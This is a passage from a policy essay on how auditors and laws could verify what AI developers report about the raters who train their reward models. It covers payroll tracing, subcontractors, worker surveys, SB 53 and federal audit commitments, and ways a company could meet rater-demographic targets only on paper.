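Testing a finished model can't reveal its raters' countries or wages the way testing a carton of juice can reveal its vitamin C content. Shen and colleagues state that querying a model can't show whether a company accurately reported what it paid its data workers.

The reward model learns only from raters' choices, and very different pools of raters can make the same choices. In the earlier example, the pool preferred answer X 60 per cent of the time when group A supplied 80 per cent of the judgments and group B the rest. A pool from a single town where people prefer X 60 per cent of the time would give exactly the same scores. If the two pools matched on every comparison, nobody could tell the resulting chatbots apart.

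Asking a chatbot who rated its answers doesn't help, because its reply is only a guess unless its training data described the raters. Testing the chatbot can sometimes cast doubt on a developer's claims. If a developer reports thousands of Hindi-speaking raters and its chatbot makes basic mistakes in Hindi, a reader might reasonably ask what those raters did. But the mistakes could also come from too little Hindi text in pretraining.

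Cryptography could eventually make some disclosures checkable. Shen and colleagues propose research on methods that would let a developer commit to a dataset before training, in a form it couldn't secretly alter, and later prove that every training step used only that data. This would prevent a company from showing auditors one set of judgments and training on another, but it wouldn't prove that the judgments marked "Nigeria" came from Nigeria.

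### Tracing judgments back to people

An auditor has to connect the judgments to the people who made them. The most direct method is to draw a random sample of judgments from the data the developer used in training, then trace each one to a rater's number, a vendor's personnel record and a payment. Sampling judgments instead of raters makes the raters who made the most judgments most likely to appear, which is appropriate because they have the most influence on the model.

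The sample needn't be large to reveal widespread falsification. If 5 per cent of judgments carry a false country, the chance that a random sample of n judgments includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 64 per cent for 20 judgments and 95 per cent for 60. The auditor still has to recognise the false record, which may take a phone call or a video interview.

Auditors should trace judgments to payments to find invented raters, and also trace payments to judgments to find real raters whose work the developer discarded or left out of its report. If a company paid 400 people in Kenya but none of their judgments reached the final dataset, the vendor's records would still support a claim that the company hired Kenyan raters. Only a check of the training data would show that those raters had no influence.

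| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor records | Countries, languages, hiring tests and dates | Subcontractors' staff, false locations, traits that nobody recorded |
| Payroll sample | That the raters exist, and what they earned | Unpaid hours, or another person using a rater's account |
| Preference data | Label shares, agreement, discarded judgments | Whether the recorded backgrounds are true |
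| Training code and logs | The weight of each judgment and the share of AI feedback | Who the human raters were |
| Confidential survey of raters | Working language, beliefs, instructions as raters understood them | People who have left or don't answer |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, undisclosed filters | Errors that no insider notices or dares to report |

Subcontracting makes these records harder to assemble. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 who worked for 28 vendors. One vendor, GlobalLogic, employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. An auditor with access only to the developer and GlobalLogic might never see the staffing firms' payrolls. A law would have to require developers to write audit rights into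 their contracts, and vendors to pass those terms down to every subcontractor.

The respondents had typically spent one year with their current employer, so an auditor who arrived 18 months after a model's training might find that many of its raters had left. Developers could reduce this problem by having the auditor take samples while the ratings are coming in.

### What raters themselves can reveal

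Some facts may not appear in anyone's records. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 87 per cent of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. In interviews, some said they were frustrated that they couldn't give nuanced feedback on AI answers. A company could publish excellent guidelines and a balanced table of rater nationalities even if its raters were rushed and didn't understand their work.

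Workers can also correct official figures on pay. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A payroll sample would show $15 an hour for someone with the median wage and hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week, but counting that time, they would earn about $13.60.

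The survey is much weaker evidence about who the raters are. Of the respondents who gave their gender, 52 per cent were women and 39 per cent men. Of those who gave their race, 80 per cent were White, 10 per cent Hispanic, 9 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander and 8 per cent Black. The organisers, who were campaigning for better conditions, recruited through social media and workers' networks, which would favour people already in touch with a union or unhappy with their jobs. They also included content moderators and people who rate search results. For these reasons, the figures are not a reliable profile of the raters behind any chatbot.

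An official auditor could get better evidence by inviting a random sample from the vendors' full lists of current and former workers to answer the same questions. The answers would have to stay confidential. Most of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study remained anonymous because they could face retaliation. The organisers also want data workers to be able to organise without fear of breaching restrictive non-disclosure agreements. A disclosure law could make such agreements unenforceable when a rater speaks to an auditor or regulator.

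Complaints can prompt investigations that routine checks would not. Shen and colleagues expect that the push to verify claims about the data supply chain may have to come from data workers, vendors or consumers who know that a report is wrong, and they suggest that regulators use complaints to censure companies that hide labour practices. They cite press investigations, which revealed that Kenyan annotators for large AI companies did traumatising work without job security. A manager at a vendor or an engineer at a developer could also reveal, for example, a filter that removed most raters from one country. These people would need protection because they would be easy to identify.

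### Do existing audits reach the raters?

California has considered requiring outside checks on AI companies. Its law on frontier models, SB 53, grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favoured a "trust but verify" approach. The report warned that transparency alone is insufficient, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. A California State Assembly analysis from mid-2025 describes amendments to the bill that would have required third-party assessments. But the final law does not require independent audits, as Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without such a requirement the state may enforce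 the law only in fairly egregious cases.

In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing companies' claims. They highlight choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' safety plans should be and how to sort incident reports, all of which concern the risks of advanced models. An inspector who followed SB 53 closely could verify a company's tests of whether its models help with cyberattacks without learning where any of its raters lived.

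At the federal level, outside auditing rests on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they later agreed that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

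These commitments concern model safety, and none mentions raters, vendors or preference data. An auditor could argue that the people who judge dangerous answers affect safety, and ask to see how the company recruited and instructed them. But the company could limit the auditor's contract to security and dangerous capabilities. Even if read broadly, the commitments would probably cover only raters who work on safety, leaving out those who judge advice about marriage or religion.

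The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and would benefit from strict standards, but the question also matters for raters, because checking a vendor's payroll in Nairobi takes different skills from testing whether a model can write malware. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

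### Meeting a target on paper

A developer can meet a target for rater demographics, and report it honestly in an audited document, without changing the judgments that rater demographics are most likely to affect. Suppose a law requires a developer to collect 20 per cent of its judgments from raters in Nigeria. The developer collects 1 million judgments, 900,000 on computer code and 100,000 on social advice. Nigerian raters supply 199,000 of the judgments on code and 1,000 of those on social advice. The developer meets the target exactly, but Nigerian raters supply only 1 per cent of the judgments on social advice, where their views are most likely to differ from those of other raters.

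A developer could also get around the rule by weighting judgments. If Nigerian raters supply 20 per cent of the judgments and the developer counts each as half a judgment, their influence on the reward model falls to about 11 per cent. The developer could calculate the shares before its quality checks remove people, or count Nigerians who have lived in Texas for 20 years as Nigerian raters. Just as food companies over-reported sesame, it could advertise "raters in more than 60 countries" when most of those countries supplied only a handful of labels. Shen and colleagues warn that developers may use similar tactics with training data, relabelling, reprocessing or cherry-picking datasets instead of changing their practices.

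Medical researchers have also recorded participants' demographics without comparing results between groups. Only 9 per cent of the breast cancer trials analysed their results by race or ethnicity. A developer that recruits raters from many countries but never compares their judgments by country would be doing much the same.

A law could block the simplest evasions by requiring developers to report label shares for each broad subject, calculated from the judgments they actually used, with any weights applied. Auditors could choose some of the subjects after training, so that the company couldn't prepare only for the ones it expected. Each added breakdown would make the report longer and harder for ordinary readers to use, so the public version could give a few shares on contested subjects while auditors checked the rest.
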